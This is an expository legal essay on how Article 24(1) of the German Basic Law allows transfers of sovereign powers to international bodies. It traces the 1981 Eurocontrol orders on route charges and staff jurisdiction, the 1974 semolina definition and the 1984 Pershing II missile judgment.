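# Article 24 of the German Basic Law and the Eurocontrol decisions: transferring sovereign powers to international bodies

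## The constitutional rules for joining international bodies

Article 24 of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, allows Germany to transfer sovereign powers (*Hoheitsrechte*) to international bodies. A sovereign power is a single piece of public authority, such as the power to give a binding order or levy a charge. In two orders of 1981, the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether statutes and official acts comply with the Basic Law, applied Article 24 to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The court has since built on those orders in disputes about NATO missiles, the European Schools and the European Patent Office. If states set up an international agency for artificial intelligence modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Eurocontrol cases would, on one view, be the most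 direct precedent.

### One sentence from 1949

In the English translation of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), paragraph 1 of Article 24 reads in full: "The Federation may, by a law, transfer sovereign powers to international organisations." The Federation is the central state, as distinct from the federal states (*Länder*) such as Bavaria or Hesse, and "by a law" means by an ordinary statute. "International organisations" is a loose translation of *zwischenstaatliche Einrichtungen*, which is closer to "intergovernmental institutions", meaning bodies that states create by treaty and that can receive sovereign powers.

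The term "transfer" is also a little misleading, because Germany gives up only its exclusive authority over a matter. This allows an international body's acts to take effect in Germany alongside or instead of German ones. According to *Zum Begriff der Souveränität und zur Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten* (2023), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lawyers generally agree that Germany can transfer one or more legislative, executive or judicial powers, but not its public authority as a whole.

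The Parliamentary Council, which wrote the Basic Law, had 65 delegates from the West German state parliaments and five non-voting delegates from Berlin. It first met in Bonn in September 1948, on a mandate from the Western occupying powers, and adopted the constitution on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. Article 24(1) was already in the draft that a convention at Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria had prepared in August 1948. The *Synopse*, which prints this draft beside the final text, shows the same sentence in both columns, including the words "by a law".

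The framers wanted peace and a united Europe. Bermanseder (1998), in *Die europäische Idee im Parlamentarischen Rat*, describes Article 24 as a deliberate turn away from the closed nation state at a time when states were becoming more interdependent. The preamble of 1949 expressed the German people's will to serve world peace as an equal member of a united Europe, an idea that no earlier German constitution had contained. Article 24(1) was also unusual internationally for its time, and Bermanseder finds only rough parallels in the preamble of the French constitution and Article 11 of the Italian one. The Allies also wanted the new state tied firmly into western Europe, so their instructions to the framers agreed with what the framers wanted.

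The Parliamentary Council was setting rules for how Germany would share its powers with other countries even though Germany did not yet have a foreign policy of its own. Carlo Schmid, a leading Social Democrat on the council, told his colleagues on 8 September 1948 that they could write a basic law only for a fragment of a state, because the occupying powers were keeping control of foreign relations, among other things.

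### Why an ordinary statute

The words "by a law" matter more for the later cases than the preamble does. An ordinary statute needs a majority of the votes cast in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament (Article 42(2)). An amendment of the Basic Law needs two thirds of all the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states (Article 79(2)). It must also expressly change the constitution's text (Article 79(1)). If 400 members of a 600-member Bundestag vote, a statute passes with 201 votes, but an amendment would need all 400.

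A government with a normal majority can therefore usually take Germany into an international body without the opposition's help. The text of the constitution stays the same, even though another body may now exercise a power that only German authorities used to hold. The framers probably chose not to require a constitutional amendment mainly because they wanted the state to be open to cooperation. The occupation may have been another, minor reason. Schmid's list of Allied restrictions included approval of every constitutional amendment, but the Allies also controlled foreign relations and could have stopped an unwelcome treaty either way.

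A transfer of powers is easier to make than a constitutional amendment but harder to reverse. A later parliament with the necessary majority can reverse an amendment on its own, whereas a transferred power lies with a body to which other states belong. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that the Constitutional Court, in a case about the European Union, called transfers revocable in principle. They add that the Court later said, more cautiously, that Germany cannot simply take such powers back in the way it could undo an amendment.

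A bill that transfers sovereign powers needs only an ordinary majority, except in certain doubtful cases that have since caused trouble. Article 76 compensates slightly by giving the Bundesrat more time to comment. It has nine weeks instead of the usual six for a government bill, and the government cannot shorten the period by declaring the bill urgent. The same rules apply to bills that amend the Basic Law.

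### A duty to act and a power to act

Most treaties Germany signs transfer no sovereign powers. Suppose the Baltic states, Germany included, signed a treaty in which each promised to make its shipowners install a second radio on every cargo ship in the region. The treaty itself would not oblige an owner in Rostock to do anything. She would have to buy the radio only once the Bundestag passed a statute requiring it. A German authority would enforce that statute, and she could challenge the authority in a German court. If the Bundestag did nothing, Germany would be in breach of the treaty, but the owner would still not need a second radio.

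Or the same states could set up a Baltic radio office and give it the power to order owners to install radios and to fine those who refuse. Now a letter from the office binds the owner in Rostock on its own, without any German act in between. This is what lawyers mean by direct effect on individuals, and it is the plain case for Article 24(1). (Whether a transfer can exist without it is one of the points on which the later cases turn.)

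König (2000), in *Die Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten im Rahmen des europäischen Integrationsprozesses*, draws the same distinction between actual organisations. The Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development rest on cooperation between governments. The European Communities, from which the European Union grew, could make rules that directly bound citizens and authorities in the member states, and had their own court to enforce them. König calls such bodies supranational. In Bermanseder's view, Article 24(1) went beyond the traditional forms of international cooperation because it made it possible to create bodies with such authority.

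The difference also affects the shipowner's legal protection. Under Article 1(3), the basic rights bind the legislature, the executive and the judiciary, which everybody understands to mean the German branches of government. The radio office belongs to none of these, so if it treats her unfairly, it is not obvious which rights she can invoke against it or which court will hear her.

### The provisions around Article 24(1)

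Under Article 59(2), treaties that regulate Germany's political relations or touch on subjects of federal legislation need parliament's consent in the form of a federal statute, whether or not they transfer powers. This statute, known as the act of approval, also gives the treaty force in Germany. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the prevailing view is that the same statute also makes the transfer under Article 24(1) when the treaty contains one. Because an act of approval can look the same in either case, one has to read the treaty to find out whether parliament has transferred powers or only accepted obligations.

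Article 24(2) allows the Federation to join a system of collective security, in which states undertake to keep the peace together. By joining, the Federation consents to limitations on its sovereign powers. In the Herrenchiemsee draft, this paragraph opened with the words "in particular", which made collective security a special case of the transfers in paragraph 1. The final text omits those words and provides for limiting powers alongside transferring them. A state limits a power by promising to hold back in using it and transfers one by letting somebody else use it. NATO came into a line of cases that began with air traffic because this distinction is harder to apply to a military alliance with foreign weapons on German soil, which can look like either.

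The federal states have a more limited version of the same power. Article 24(1a), added by the constitutional reform of 1992, allows them to transfer sovereign powers to cross-border institutions in neighbouring regions, such as a joint body with a district on the French side of the Rhine. They may do so only in matters for which they are responsible, and only with the Federal Government's consent.

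The larger product of that reform was Article 23, on the European Union. Until then European integration had rested on Article 24(1), which the federal states had good reason to dislike. According to the explanatory memorandum to a bill in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 11/7391*, from the parliament of 1987 to 1990, the Federation could transfer sovereign powers by ordinary statute, including powers that belonged to the states. The bill would have made every transfer under Article 24(1) subject to the Bundesrat's consent, a condition that was never added to Article 24(1) but was included in Article 23. According to König, the constitutional commission of 1991 agreed quickly, chiefly at the states' urging, that the European Union needed a new and much more detailed basis. There was also a wider fear that Germany might lose its federal structure, and even its sovereign statehood, through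 integration.

Article 23 requires the European Union to be committed to democracy, the rule of law and federal principles, among other things, and to protect basic rights at a level essentially comparable to that of the Basic Law. Changes to the Union's founding treaties that alter the content of the Basic Law need the two-thirds majorities of Article 79(2). Article 24(1), by contrast, is a single sentence that sets no requirements for the body receiving powers and no limit on what it may receive, so the Constitutional Court had to work these out.

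Article 23 left Article 24(1) in force for bodies outside the European Union. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste give Eurocontrol and the European Patent Organisation as the usual examples, and Article 24(1) would also cover a worldwide agency with sovereign powers. In *Bezüge des Grundgesetzes zum Völker- und Europarecht im Lichte der Rechtsprechung*, Calliess (2020) calls Article 24 the "gate" of the open state, though the article specifies little about which powers may be transferred.

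Two further provisions are the main sources of limits on such transfers. Article 79(3) prohibits any constitutional amendment that affects the division of the Federation into federal states, their participation in principle in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the binding of all state power to law. Since even a two-thirds majority cannot change these, an ordinary statute under Article 24(1) presumably cannot either. It is less clear how much further the limits go.

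The other is Article 19(4), which allows anyone whose rights are violated by "public authority" to go to court. Georg Erler, an international lawyer, distinguished public authority from the sovereign powers of Article 24(1). He used "public authority" to mean authority in action, and "sovereign powers" to mean capacities to rule, whether or not they are in use. A transfer hands over the capacity, but the person who goes to court is challenging an action by the international body that now holds it. Article 19(4) does not specify whose public authority it means, and much of the Eurocontrol litigation comes from that gap.

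### Two ways to the Constitutional Court

The Constitutional Court can review a treaty only if someone brings a case. Two kinds of case have produced the law on Article 24(1). Both are now set out in Article 94(1) of the Basic Law, but decisions from before a recent renumbering cite them under Article 93.

One procedure is the constitutional complaint (no. 4a), which is open to anyone who claims that public authority has infringed their basic rights or certain similar rights, such as the right to a hearing in court. Firms can also bring one if the right can apply to them. Complainants must normally exhaust all other legal remedies first, so the Constitutional Court usually sees these disputes after several German courts have dealt with them. The phrase "public authority" also appears in Article 19(4) and causes the same difficulty here. If it covers only German authority, a complaint aimed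 directly at an international body is inadmissible. The complainant must then challenge a German act instead, such as the act of approval or the judgment of a German court that declined to hear the case.

The other is the dispute between constitutional organs (no. 1). The parties are the highest institutions of the Federation, such as the Bundestag and the Federal Government, or others to whom the constitution or those institutions' rules of procedure give rights of their own. A parliamentary group can be a party, but a citizen cannot. The applicant must show that an institution's rights were encroached on, for example because the government bypassed parliament by consenting to something abroad without the statute it needed.

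The type of proceeding strongly influences what the court decides. Both Eurocontrol orders arose from constitutional complaints, in which complainants argue about rights and access to judges. The missile case of 1984 was a dispute between organs, which the Green parliamentary group brought against the Federal Government. In such a dispute, a parliamentary group argues about who in Germany had to give consent. The two types of proceeding overlap somewhat. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain, the court has also read the right to vote in Article 38 as a protection against transfers so sweeping that they would hollow out the Bundestag, which allows an ordinary voter to raise what is really parliament's grievance. That development came with European integration, long after 1981.

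## Eurocontrol and the two disputes decided in 1981

West Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Eurocontrol, the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation, by a convention of 13 December 1960. The Bundestag passed the act of approval two years later, the convention came into force on 1 March 1963, and Ireland joined in 1965. According to a French Sénat report from 1971–72, the number of aircraft over western Europe kept growing after the war, and they flew higher and faster, so it seemed necessary to make a single body responsible for traffic at high altitude. A jet crosses Belgium in about twenty minutes, so purely national control meant constant handovers.

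Eurocontrol is based in Brussels and has two organs. The Permanent Commission, made up of representatives of the member states, sets policy. The Agency, run by a committee of management and a director, does the practical work. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol I* (1981), the Agency was to provide air traffic services for all members jointly in the upper airspace, which began at 7,500 metres. Below that height, each state remained responsible for its own airspace but could ask the Commission to let Eurocontrol take over there.

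### One charge for two kinds of airspace

Airlines pay for air traffic control through route charges. The convention gave Eurocontrol the power to set and collect these charges for the upper airspace. The Agency fixed the tariffs and the Commission approved them. The states kept the right to charge for the lower airspace. A flight from Munich to London uses both kinds of airspace in several countries, and the governments wanted the airline to receive a single invoice.

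They therefore concluded two sets of agreements on 8 September 1970. In a multilateral agreement, the member states agreed to set charges for their own airspace by a common procedure and to treat the upper and lower portions as a single charge. In a bilateral agreement with Eurocontrol, the German government entrusted the organisation with collecting the German charges "on its behalf" and promised to require airspace users to pay them. Eurocontrol had to pass the money on within six months, after deducting its costs.

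Parliament passed no separate act approving either agreement. Instead, the Federal Minister for Transport issued an order on 27 October 1971, relying on a clause that parliament had added to the Air Traffic Act the year before. The order published Eurocontrol's tariff for the upper airspace and applied the same rates to the lower airspace over Germany, with effect from 15 December 1971. It also made the charges payable in Brussels. Eurocontrol had no court of its own, and its terms of payment treated the Belgian courts as having jurisdiction because Brussels was the place of payment.

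### The unpaid invoices

Two German air tourism firms, named only as X and Y in the published order, refused to pay. Eurocontrol had sent each firm twelve invoices for periods ending in October 1972. These totalled $116,265.12 for X and $154,291.37 for Y, according to Stein's *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes* (1982), which reprints the German text. Eurocontrol said the firms withheld only the charges for the 1971/72 schedule, which they felt they had not been able to plan for, and had paid since then.

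Both firms sued Eurocontrol in the German administrative courts, which hear disputes with public authorities. They lost at every stage, but the courts had trouble agreeing on why:

- The Munich court (1973) divided X's claim by airspace. It accepted jurisdiction only over the charges for German lower airspace, and there it found that X owed the money.
- The Bavarian appeal court (1975) rejected X's whole action as inadmissible. Eurocontrol had no immunity, in its view, but the debt was payable in Brussels, so no German court was the right one.
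- The Düsseldorf court (1973) held that Eurocontrol exercised a supranational authority of its own, over which German courts had no jurisdiction.
- The appeal court for North Rhine-Westphalia (1975) thought that German courts could hear cases against Eurocontrol, but that an invoice was not the kind of official decision they could annul. It asked the Federal Administrative Court which court should hear Y's remaining claim, that it simply did not owe the charges.

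The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, decided on 16 September 1977 that only Belgian courts could hear disputes about the charges. It reasoned that a uniform charge called for uniform judicial control. The appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia then gave up its view and dismissed the rest of Y's case. In January 1979 the Federal Administrative Court refused Y a further appeal, although it conceded that the questions it had settled were "undoubtedly difficult and problematic".

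Meanwhile Eurocontrol had sued the firms in Brussels. The Commercial Court there ordered both to pay on 7 March 1974. Two higher Belgian courts rejected their appeals, and Eurocontrol began to enforce the judgments in Germany under a German-Belgian treaty of 1958. The firms brought constitutional complaints, arguing that the charge was an exercise of German public authority because it rested on German rules and Eurocontrol collected it on Germany's behalf. They also pointed out that Belgian judges would not test the German rules against the Basic Law, as the Commercial Court had declined to do so.

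Those on the other side also disagreed among themselves about what Eurocontrol was doing. Eurocontrol insisted that it collected the charges in its own name and that Germany had validly transferred the power to do so. The Minister for Transport also spoke of a transfer, but maintained that Eurocontrol exercised no public authority in this matter, whether German, foreign or its own, and merely sent out monthly invoices under private law.

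On 23 June 1981 the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints, and the Belgian judgments stood. The court could have explained its decision in a few lines. In 1974 the same panel had given only very brief reasons for refusing to take up what was probably another complaint about these charges. Stein suspects that the judges wrote at length in 1981 because they wanted to settle more than the case before them, in particular their position on the law of the European Communities.

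### The programmer in Karlsruhe

The second case concerned the employment of a Mr H. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol II* (1981), he began work as a programmer at Eurocontrol's Karlsruhe office on 1 September 1974. His letter of engagement set a five-year term. In 1976 the Director-General made him a "permanent official", but the appointment document still contained the five-year limit. H. sued in the Karlsruhe Administrative Court in February 1979 for a finding that his employment would not end that August.

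Since the case was unlikely to be over in time, he also asked for an interim order requiring Eurocontrol to keep employing him until the judgment, or at least to keep paying two thirds of his salary. The Karlsruhe court refused on 5 July 1979 because it thought German courts had no jurisdiction. On 7 August the appeal court for Baden-Württemberg agreed and pointed him to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. The ILO is a United Nations agency, but other international organisations can accept its tribunal as the court for their own staff, as Eurocontrol had done.

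H. had a better textual argument than the airlines. When the member states signed the convention in 1960, they declared that nothing in it restricted the jurisdiction of national courts over disputes between Eurocontrol and the Agency's personnel. Eurocontrol's conditions of employment also referred disputes to the tribunal only "in the absence of a competent national jurisdiction". The appeal court read the declaration as a transitional rule from a time when national administrations lent Eurocontrol its staff, and it read the quoted phrase as meaning that national courts were not competent. Neither reading is obvious from the words, but the court gave weight to the fact that the member states had approved the move to the Geneva tribunal without objection.

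The Constitutional Court dismissed H.'s complaint, which concerned only the refusal of interim protection, on 10 November 1981. The main action in Karlsruhe was still pending because both sides had agreed to suspend it, so the Constitutional Court did not decide whether Eurocontrol should have kept him on.

### The questions before the Court

To dispose of two sets of invoices and a fixed-term contract, the Court had to deal with questions that could arise for almost any international body:

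- When Eurocontrol sends an invoice to a German firm, is that German public authority, against which Article 19(4) guarantees access to a court, or non-German public authority?
- Do German courts have a fallback jurisdiction if the legal protection against an international body is inadequate?
- Article 24(1) requires a statute. Could Eurocontrol receive the power to collect charges for the lower airspace through two agreements between governments and a ministerial order?
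- What limits does the Basic Law place on the content of a transfer, and did the Belgian courts and the Geneva tribunal offer enough protection to satisfy them?
- Does Germany transfer a sovereign power at all when it lets an organisation make rules for its own employees?
- Does general international law contain any rule against sending those employees to a tribunal such as the ILO's?

The last two questions arose only in H.'s case. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1981* (1983), a survey of that year's case law, accordingly lists the airline case under the transfer of sovereign rights but introduces H.'s case under general rules of international law.

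Nobody in either case challenged air traffic control itself. The firms used Eurocontrol's services and objected to the charges, and H. wanted to go on working there. A controller's instruction to a pilot is a much more forceful use of public power than an invoice, and lives can depend on it, but no pilot or airline asked the Court whether Eurocontrol could validly give such instructions. Both orders are rulings about money and staff, which matters when applying them to a body with strong powers of command.

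### What became of the powers

By the time the Court decided, the member states had agreed to take air traffic control back. The German government's memorandum in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Protokoll vom 12. Februar 1981* (1983) describes how little of the original plan they had carried out. France and Britain ratified the convention but declared early in the 1960s that they could not let Eurocontrol operate in their airspace. Ireland let Eurocontrol build a control centre at Shannon but then ran the centre itself. The Netherlands hosted another at Maastricht but kept controlling its upper airspace from Amsterdam. Only Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg were willing to hand over executive tasks. Even the Karlsruhe centre, which Eurocontrol ran, never received cross-border functions.

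The convention's first twenty-year term was due to end in February 1983, and a member that wanted to leave had to give notice two years earlier. According to the government, France and Britain would have given notice, and the organisation would have been dissolved. To prevent this, the members signed a protocol on 12 February 1981 that preserved Eurocontrol but removed its general task of controlling the upper airspace. On 23 June 1981, the day of the first Eurocontrol order, the Bundestag's transport committee reported that there was no alternative to adapting the convention.

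Under the protocol, the Karlsruhe and Shannon centres passed to national administration. An earlier version of the German bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Protokoll vom 12. Februar 1981* (1982), put the cost of taking over Karlsruhe at 15.88 million marks in the first year. The government expected to recover more than that by 1986, mainly because it would no longer have to help pay 145 Eurocontrol employees. The Bundesrat objected to what it called renationalisation and asked the government to withdraw the bill and negotiate again. The government replied that it could not make other states perform duties they had been refusing to perform since 1963. When the bill returned in 1983, the Bundesrat merely noted that the original aim had failed.

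Eurocontrol kept the power to collect charges, which the firms had attacked, but lost its own right to charge for the upper airspace, so all route charges became national again. The members liked the central billing system, however, and replaced the agreements of 1970 with a new one, also signed on 12 February 1981. The Irish government's *Multilateral Agreement relating to Route Charges* (2007) lists eleven states as parties, including Austria, Spain and Switzerland, which were not then members of Eurocontrol. The German memorandum treats calculating and setting these charges as sovereign acts that Germany transfers under Article 24(1), and this time the government put the agreement before parliament. Eurocontrol had taken X and Y to court in Brussels, but under the bill, if a firm refused to pay in Germany, a German authority would issue a payment order and the federal revenue administration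 would enforce it.

The return of air traffic control to the states did not include the Maastricht centre, which the protocol left under Eurocontrol until they could settle its future. In November 1986 Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed that the centre should continue to work for all four. The amended convention allows member states to ask Eurocontrol to run air traffic services for them (Article 2(2) of the *Internationales Übereinkommen über Zusammenarbeit zur Sicherung der Luftfahrt «EUROCONTROL»*, 1960, in the version that Switzerland still listed as current in November 2015). Under Article 16, pilots must then follow the Agency's instructions except in cases of force majeure. Article 17 lets Agency staff record breaches of the air traffic rules, and national courts must give these records the same weight as those of their own officials.

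This division of work remains in place in 2025–26. Eurocontrol now has more than forty member states, and its main work for them is planning, coordinating traffic flow and collecting route charges. Its controllers at Maastricht, in the Netherlands, also give binding instructions to aircraft in the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany, including Hanover. The Karlsruhe centre, now part of the federally owned company DFS Deutsche Flugsicherung, handles the upper airspace over the rest of Germany.

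## What counts as a transfer of sovereign powers

Article 24(1) applies only if Germany transfers a sovereign power. A treaty that transfers none, however important, needs no statute under that article and is not subject to its limits. The Basic Law does not explain what a transfer is, but the Constitutional Court did so in a case about corn semolina, seven years before the Eurocontrol orders.

### The definition of 1974

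A German trading firm held a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of semolina. Regulations of the European Economic Community required it to lodge a deposit, which it would lose if it did not export the full amount in time. The firm used only part of the licence, and the German grain authority declared 17,026.47 marks forfeit. The Frankfurt Administrative Court thought the scheme violated the Basic Law and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to rule. Its *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974) held that no fundamental right barred the scheme.

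The judges first had to explain how a rule made in Brussels could bind a firm in Germany. Article 24 refers to transferring sovereign powers, but they wrote that this "cannot be taken literally". They read the article as allowing Germany to open its legal order, by withdrawing its exclusive claim to govern on its own territory and leaving room for law from another source to apply there directly.

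In Eurocontrol I, the Federal Constitutional Court described the authority of international bodies as a special one, which states create by treaty and which is separate from their own. König likewise treats the founding treaty as the origin of a new and autonomous authority. On this view, the bodies do not receive powers that Germany already had, as the word "transfer" suggests. The Court pointed out that Community institutions could make laws that no German body has the power to make under the Basic Law. The Bundestag, for example, could never have regulated French grain exporters, so it cannot have handed over a power to do so. Nor could Germany have given Eurocontrol a right to charge airlines for crossing Belgium. The German statute opens Germany to the new authority's law and requires courts and officials to apply it.

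Unlike a sale, a transfer of sovereign powers may leave Germany with a power of the same kind. For example, the clause that parliament added to the Air Traffic Act in 1970 allowed either the German air navigation authority or Eurocontrol to collect the charges.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste distinguish internal sovereignty, a state's final say over people and things on its territory, from external sovereignty, its freedom from the orders of other states. On their account, a transfer under Article 24(1) affects only internal sovereignty. An organisation cannot receive the power to commit Germany under international law. Germany must also be a member of the organisation and have some say in what it does.

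In an order on the European Patent Office, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) repeated that Article 24(1) opens the domestic legal order to law from other sources, and added that such law needs no German act of implementation or enforcement. This addition should not be read too strictly, because the definition comes from the semolina case, where a German authority had sent the notice. The firm's duty to export or lose its deposit came from the Community's regulations, without any German statute, and the German authority merely applied them. Direct effect seems to depend on where the duty comes from, so it is possible even when a German authority sends the notice.

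### Air traffic control and compulsory charges

In Eurocontrol I the Federal Constitutional Court had to apply this definition to an organisation with two quite different functions. It held in one sentence that air traffic control was a public task of a sovereign nature and that Eurocontrol also performed it in a sovereign manner on German territory. The Court gave no reasons and hardly needed any, since nobody disputed the point and pilots have to obey controllers' instructions.

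The charges were harder to classify as an exercise of sovereign powers, because Eurocontrol dealt with the airlines under private law. It could not enforce its invoices itself and had to sue in a commercial court in Brussels, as a private supplier would. Later in the same order, the judges saw this as an advantage for the airlines, since an airline did not face an official demand that might be enforceable without a judgment.

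The judges nevertheless held that the legal form made no difference. Levying the charge was a sovereign act because the charge was binding and exclusive, and because Eurocontrol set the amounts and terms of payment unilaterally on the basis of legal provisions. An airline can negotiate with its caterer or switch to another, but it can do neither with the route charge from Munich to London. On this reasoning, an international body can exercise a sovereign power over a firm even if it has no enforcement officers of its own.

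The power in dispute was also very narrow, but its transfer was enough to fall under Article 24(1). According to the Court, the agreements of 1970 transferred the power to set the charge in each case, to collect it and to make rules for the collection procedure.

### An organisation's power over its own staff

In the case of Mr H., the programmer in Karlsruhe, the Federal Constitutional Court was much less sure that there had been a transfer. It found that Eurocontrol had its own authority over its officials. The Director-General appointed them by a unilateral act, and staff rules governed their posts, salary classes and probation. In German terms, this looked more like public law than an ordinary employment contract. If public character were enough, Germany would have transferred a sovereign power here too.

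The judges nevertheless had "serious doubts". They reasoned that a transfer requires Germany to withdraw an exclusive claim to govern, and it was not clear that Germany had ever had such a claim over Eurocontrol's officials. They did not explain why, but they probably meant that there were no such officials before the states created the organisation, so Germany had never governed them. The Court also noted that states commonly let the organisations they set up make rules and decisions about their own staff.

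H. worked in Karlsruhe, and a German court would normally hear a dispute about a job there. Rules that send him to a tribunal in Geneva instead arguably take something away from German authority. The Court did not have to decide whether this was a transfer, because it found no constitutional objection either way. Its doubts about a transfer still help distinguish two questions it had answered together in the airline case, namely whether a power is public in character and whether Germany gave anything up by granting it.

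### The older view: reaching the individual

Both questions differ slightly from whether the body can bind people in Germany directly. German lawyers call this effect *Durchgriff* ("reaching through"), because the organisation's act reaches through the state to the individual. On the older view, a transfer requires *Durchgriff*. König calls it the decisive criterion for whether Article 24(1) applies.

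The Federal Constitutional Court's own language encouraged this view. The 1974 definition ends by referring to outside law that applies directly in Germany, and the firms in the first two leading cases had each lost money, or been about to, under such rules. In Eurocontrol I, the Court said it interpreted the requirement of a statute strictly partly because organisations outside the German legislature's influence could intervene in the German legal system with direct effects on the people subject to it. But the judges added "depending on their powers", so they may have regarded direct effect as a possible result of a transfer rather than a necessary one.

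The test distinguishes fairly clearly between the Baltic treaty that obliges Germany to pass a law about ships' radios and the radio office that writes directly to the shipowner. It also explains why the Basic Law needs Article 24(1) in addition to its ordinary rules on treaties. As the Federal Constitutional Court put it in 2022, a legislature that transfers sovereign powers also makes it possible for others to restrict its citizens' fundamental rights.

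However, a body can take extremely serious action on German territory without giving anyone there an order. Firing a nuclear missile is the most extreme example, and it became the subject of a case in 1983.

### The Greens and the missiles

In the Double-Track Decision of 12 December 1979, the foreign and defence ministers of the NATO states agreed in Brussels to station new American medium-range missiles in western Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union about such weapons. West Germany was to host Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles (unmanned aircraft), all under American control. The negotiations in Geneva produced no agreement, and on 16 November 1983 the Federal Government gave its final consent to the deployment.

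The Constitutional Court received an application from the Green parliamentary group on the same day. The Greens asked it to find that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by consenting without an act of parliament. The Bundestag had debated the missiles several times, and on 22 November a majority expressly approved the government's consent. But it did so by resolution, and the Greens argued that the constitution required a statute.

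According to an older translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Pershing II and Cruise Missile . . . Decision II* (1984), the Greens argued that the government had transferred sovereign powers to the head of another state, which Article 24 did not allow. They also argued that the weapons could be used in ways that international law prohibited, and that a decision with such grave consequences for the population belonged to the legislature in any case. At the hearing on 17 July 1984, they reworded their application to rely explicitly on Article 24(1).

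The applicants also asked the Court to hear experts. They claimed that a Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union as far as Moscow in about 12 to 14 minutes, and that such short warning times were pushing both sides towards automated decisions. They added that the missiles would stand unprotected in the open, so their owners would have to withdraw them or fire them early in a crisis. They also argued that the 108 Pershing II systems would allow the United States to pursue military aims outside the purposes of NATO. The judges refused to take this evidence because they thought the technical claims would not change the outcome even if true, and they regarded the strategic claims as political judgments that no expert could prove.

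The government, for its part, denied that it had transferred anything.

### Stationing the missiles and deciding on their use

In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the Greens that there had been a transfer of sovereign powers. It still ruled against them, by seven votes to one, because it found that statutes of 1955 already covered the transfer.

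The judges held that merely allowing the United States to station the missiles in Germany was not a transfer. Germany had not withdrawn any exclusive right in favour of a foreign power, they said, and its authority over its territory and citizens was no more restricted than before. They cited the semolina case and the 1981 passage about Eurocontrol's staff, making the doubts expressed in that passage part of the test.

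The right to decide on the use of the missiles was another matter. The government itself had called this right "part of the deployment". Under the rules that the allies had agreed, the American President had the power to authorise a launch. He had to consult the allies before a selective strike and give particular weight to those from whose soil the weapons might be fired, but he could skip the consultation if there was no time, as in a surprise attack. NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, also an American officer, would then direct the weapons once his operational command was active. Germany had no veto at any stage. For as long as its consent lasted, it could not decide alone whether anyone used these missiles from its territory. It had set aside an authority that used to be exclusively its own, in favour of a non-German one, and the Court held that this was a transfer. (It treated NATO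 as the recipient, with the President acting as one of its organs.)

One objection was that Germany had no power to give up, because it had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to receive control over nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly. The Court replied that Germany's 1983 consent to the Pershing deployment was an independent legal basis, which would remain even if the treaty ended. This shows that the consent had its own legal effect, but it does not quite explain what power Germany had held beforehand. A better answer is probably that Germany gave up its exclusive say over whether anyone could wage war from German soil, a power it had even though it never owned Pershing missiles.

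The next objection was that NATO is too loose an organisation to receive sovereign powers. Its Council's decisions are in principle only recommendations. Each member judges for itself whether an ally has been attacked and how to help, and can take back the forces it has assigned to the alliance. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that Article 24(1) does not require a transfer to be irrevocable. It also held that the power could be one that might become relevant only in the future, under conditions that might never occur, as long as the German act would be an essential legal basis for the organisation's use of it.

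The Court was surely right that a transfer of sovereign powers need not be irrevocable. The members of Eurocontrol had agreed in 1981 to take air traffic control back, and it would be strange to conclude from this that they had never transferred it. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, most legal writers agree that the constitution allows Germany to take powers back. They disagree only about the conditions, such as whether Germany needs a ground for terminating the treaty.

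The judges also rejected the older view that a transfer exists only if the organisation can take measures with direct legal consequences for individuals. They wrote that Article 24(1) does not imply this requirement. A transfer could therefore exist even if NATO's commanders had no direct command over German soldiers or inhabitants before a war began. Germany's weak position in the procedure did not matter either, because consultation was enough, at least in so sensitive an area. The Court left open what would happen if an organisation excluded German influence altogether.

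Finally, it made no difference that the government did not think it had transferred any sovereign powers. The government could say what its declaration meant in international law, and the Court accepted that meaning, but the Court had the authority to decide whether a declaration with that meaning was a transfer under the Basic Law.

### Was it right to give up the direct-effect test?

The judgment keeps the first half of the 1974 definition, in which Germany withdraws its exclusive claim, but drops the second, in which outside law applies directly. The judges gave very little reason for this beyond observing that the article contains no such requirement. That is true of the article's text but less true of their own earlier definition. König, writing sixteen years later, says the Court renounced the requirement of direct effect in this judgment, but still treats direct effect as decisive.

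In the missile case, the Court found more than a loss of Germany's freedom to decide alone. Somebody else could now exercise public power from German territory, and Germany's consent was an essential part of the legal basis for it. This offers a reply to the obvious criticism that the boundary with ordinary treaties becomes blurred, since almost every treaty prevents Germany from deciding something alone. Nobody would call it a transfer if Germany promised its neighbours not to build a power station near the border. The neighbours could complain if Germany broke its promise, but they could not build or close anything themselves.

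Article 24(1) speaks of sovereign powers, and these include executive ones. A critic could still object that the idea of opening the legal order seems out of place when an American President authorises a launch, because no outside law enters Germany and no one there receives an order that a German court might have to recognise or refuse to recognise. But the reason for requiring a statute applies here too. In Eurocontrol I the Federal Constitutional Court said that a transfer changes the distribution of powers in the constitution and is therefore, in substance, a constitutional amendment. Giving away the decision on nuclear weapons changes that distribution at least as much as giving away the collection of route charges. It would be odd if Article 24(1) covered the charges billed to Firm X, in twelve invoices averaging less than $10,000 each, but not the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

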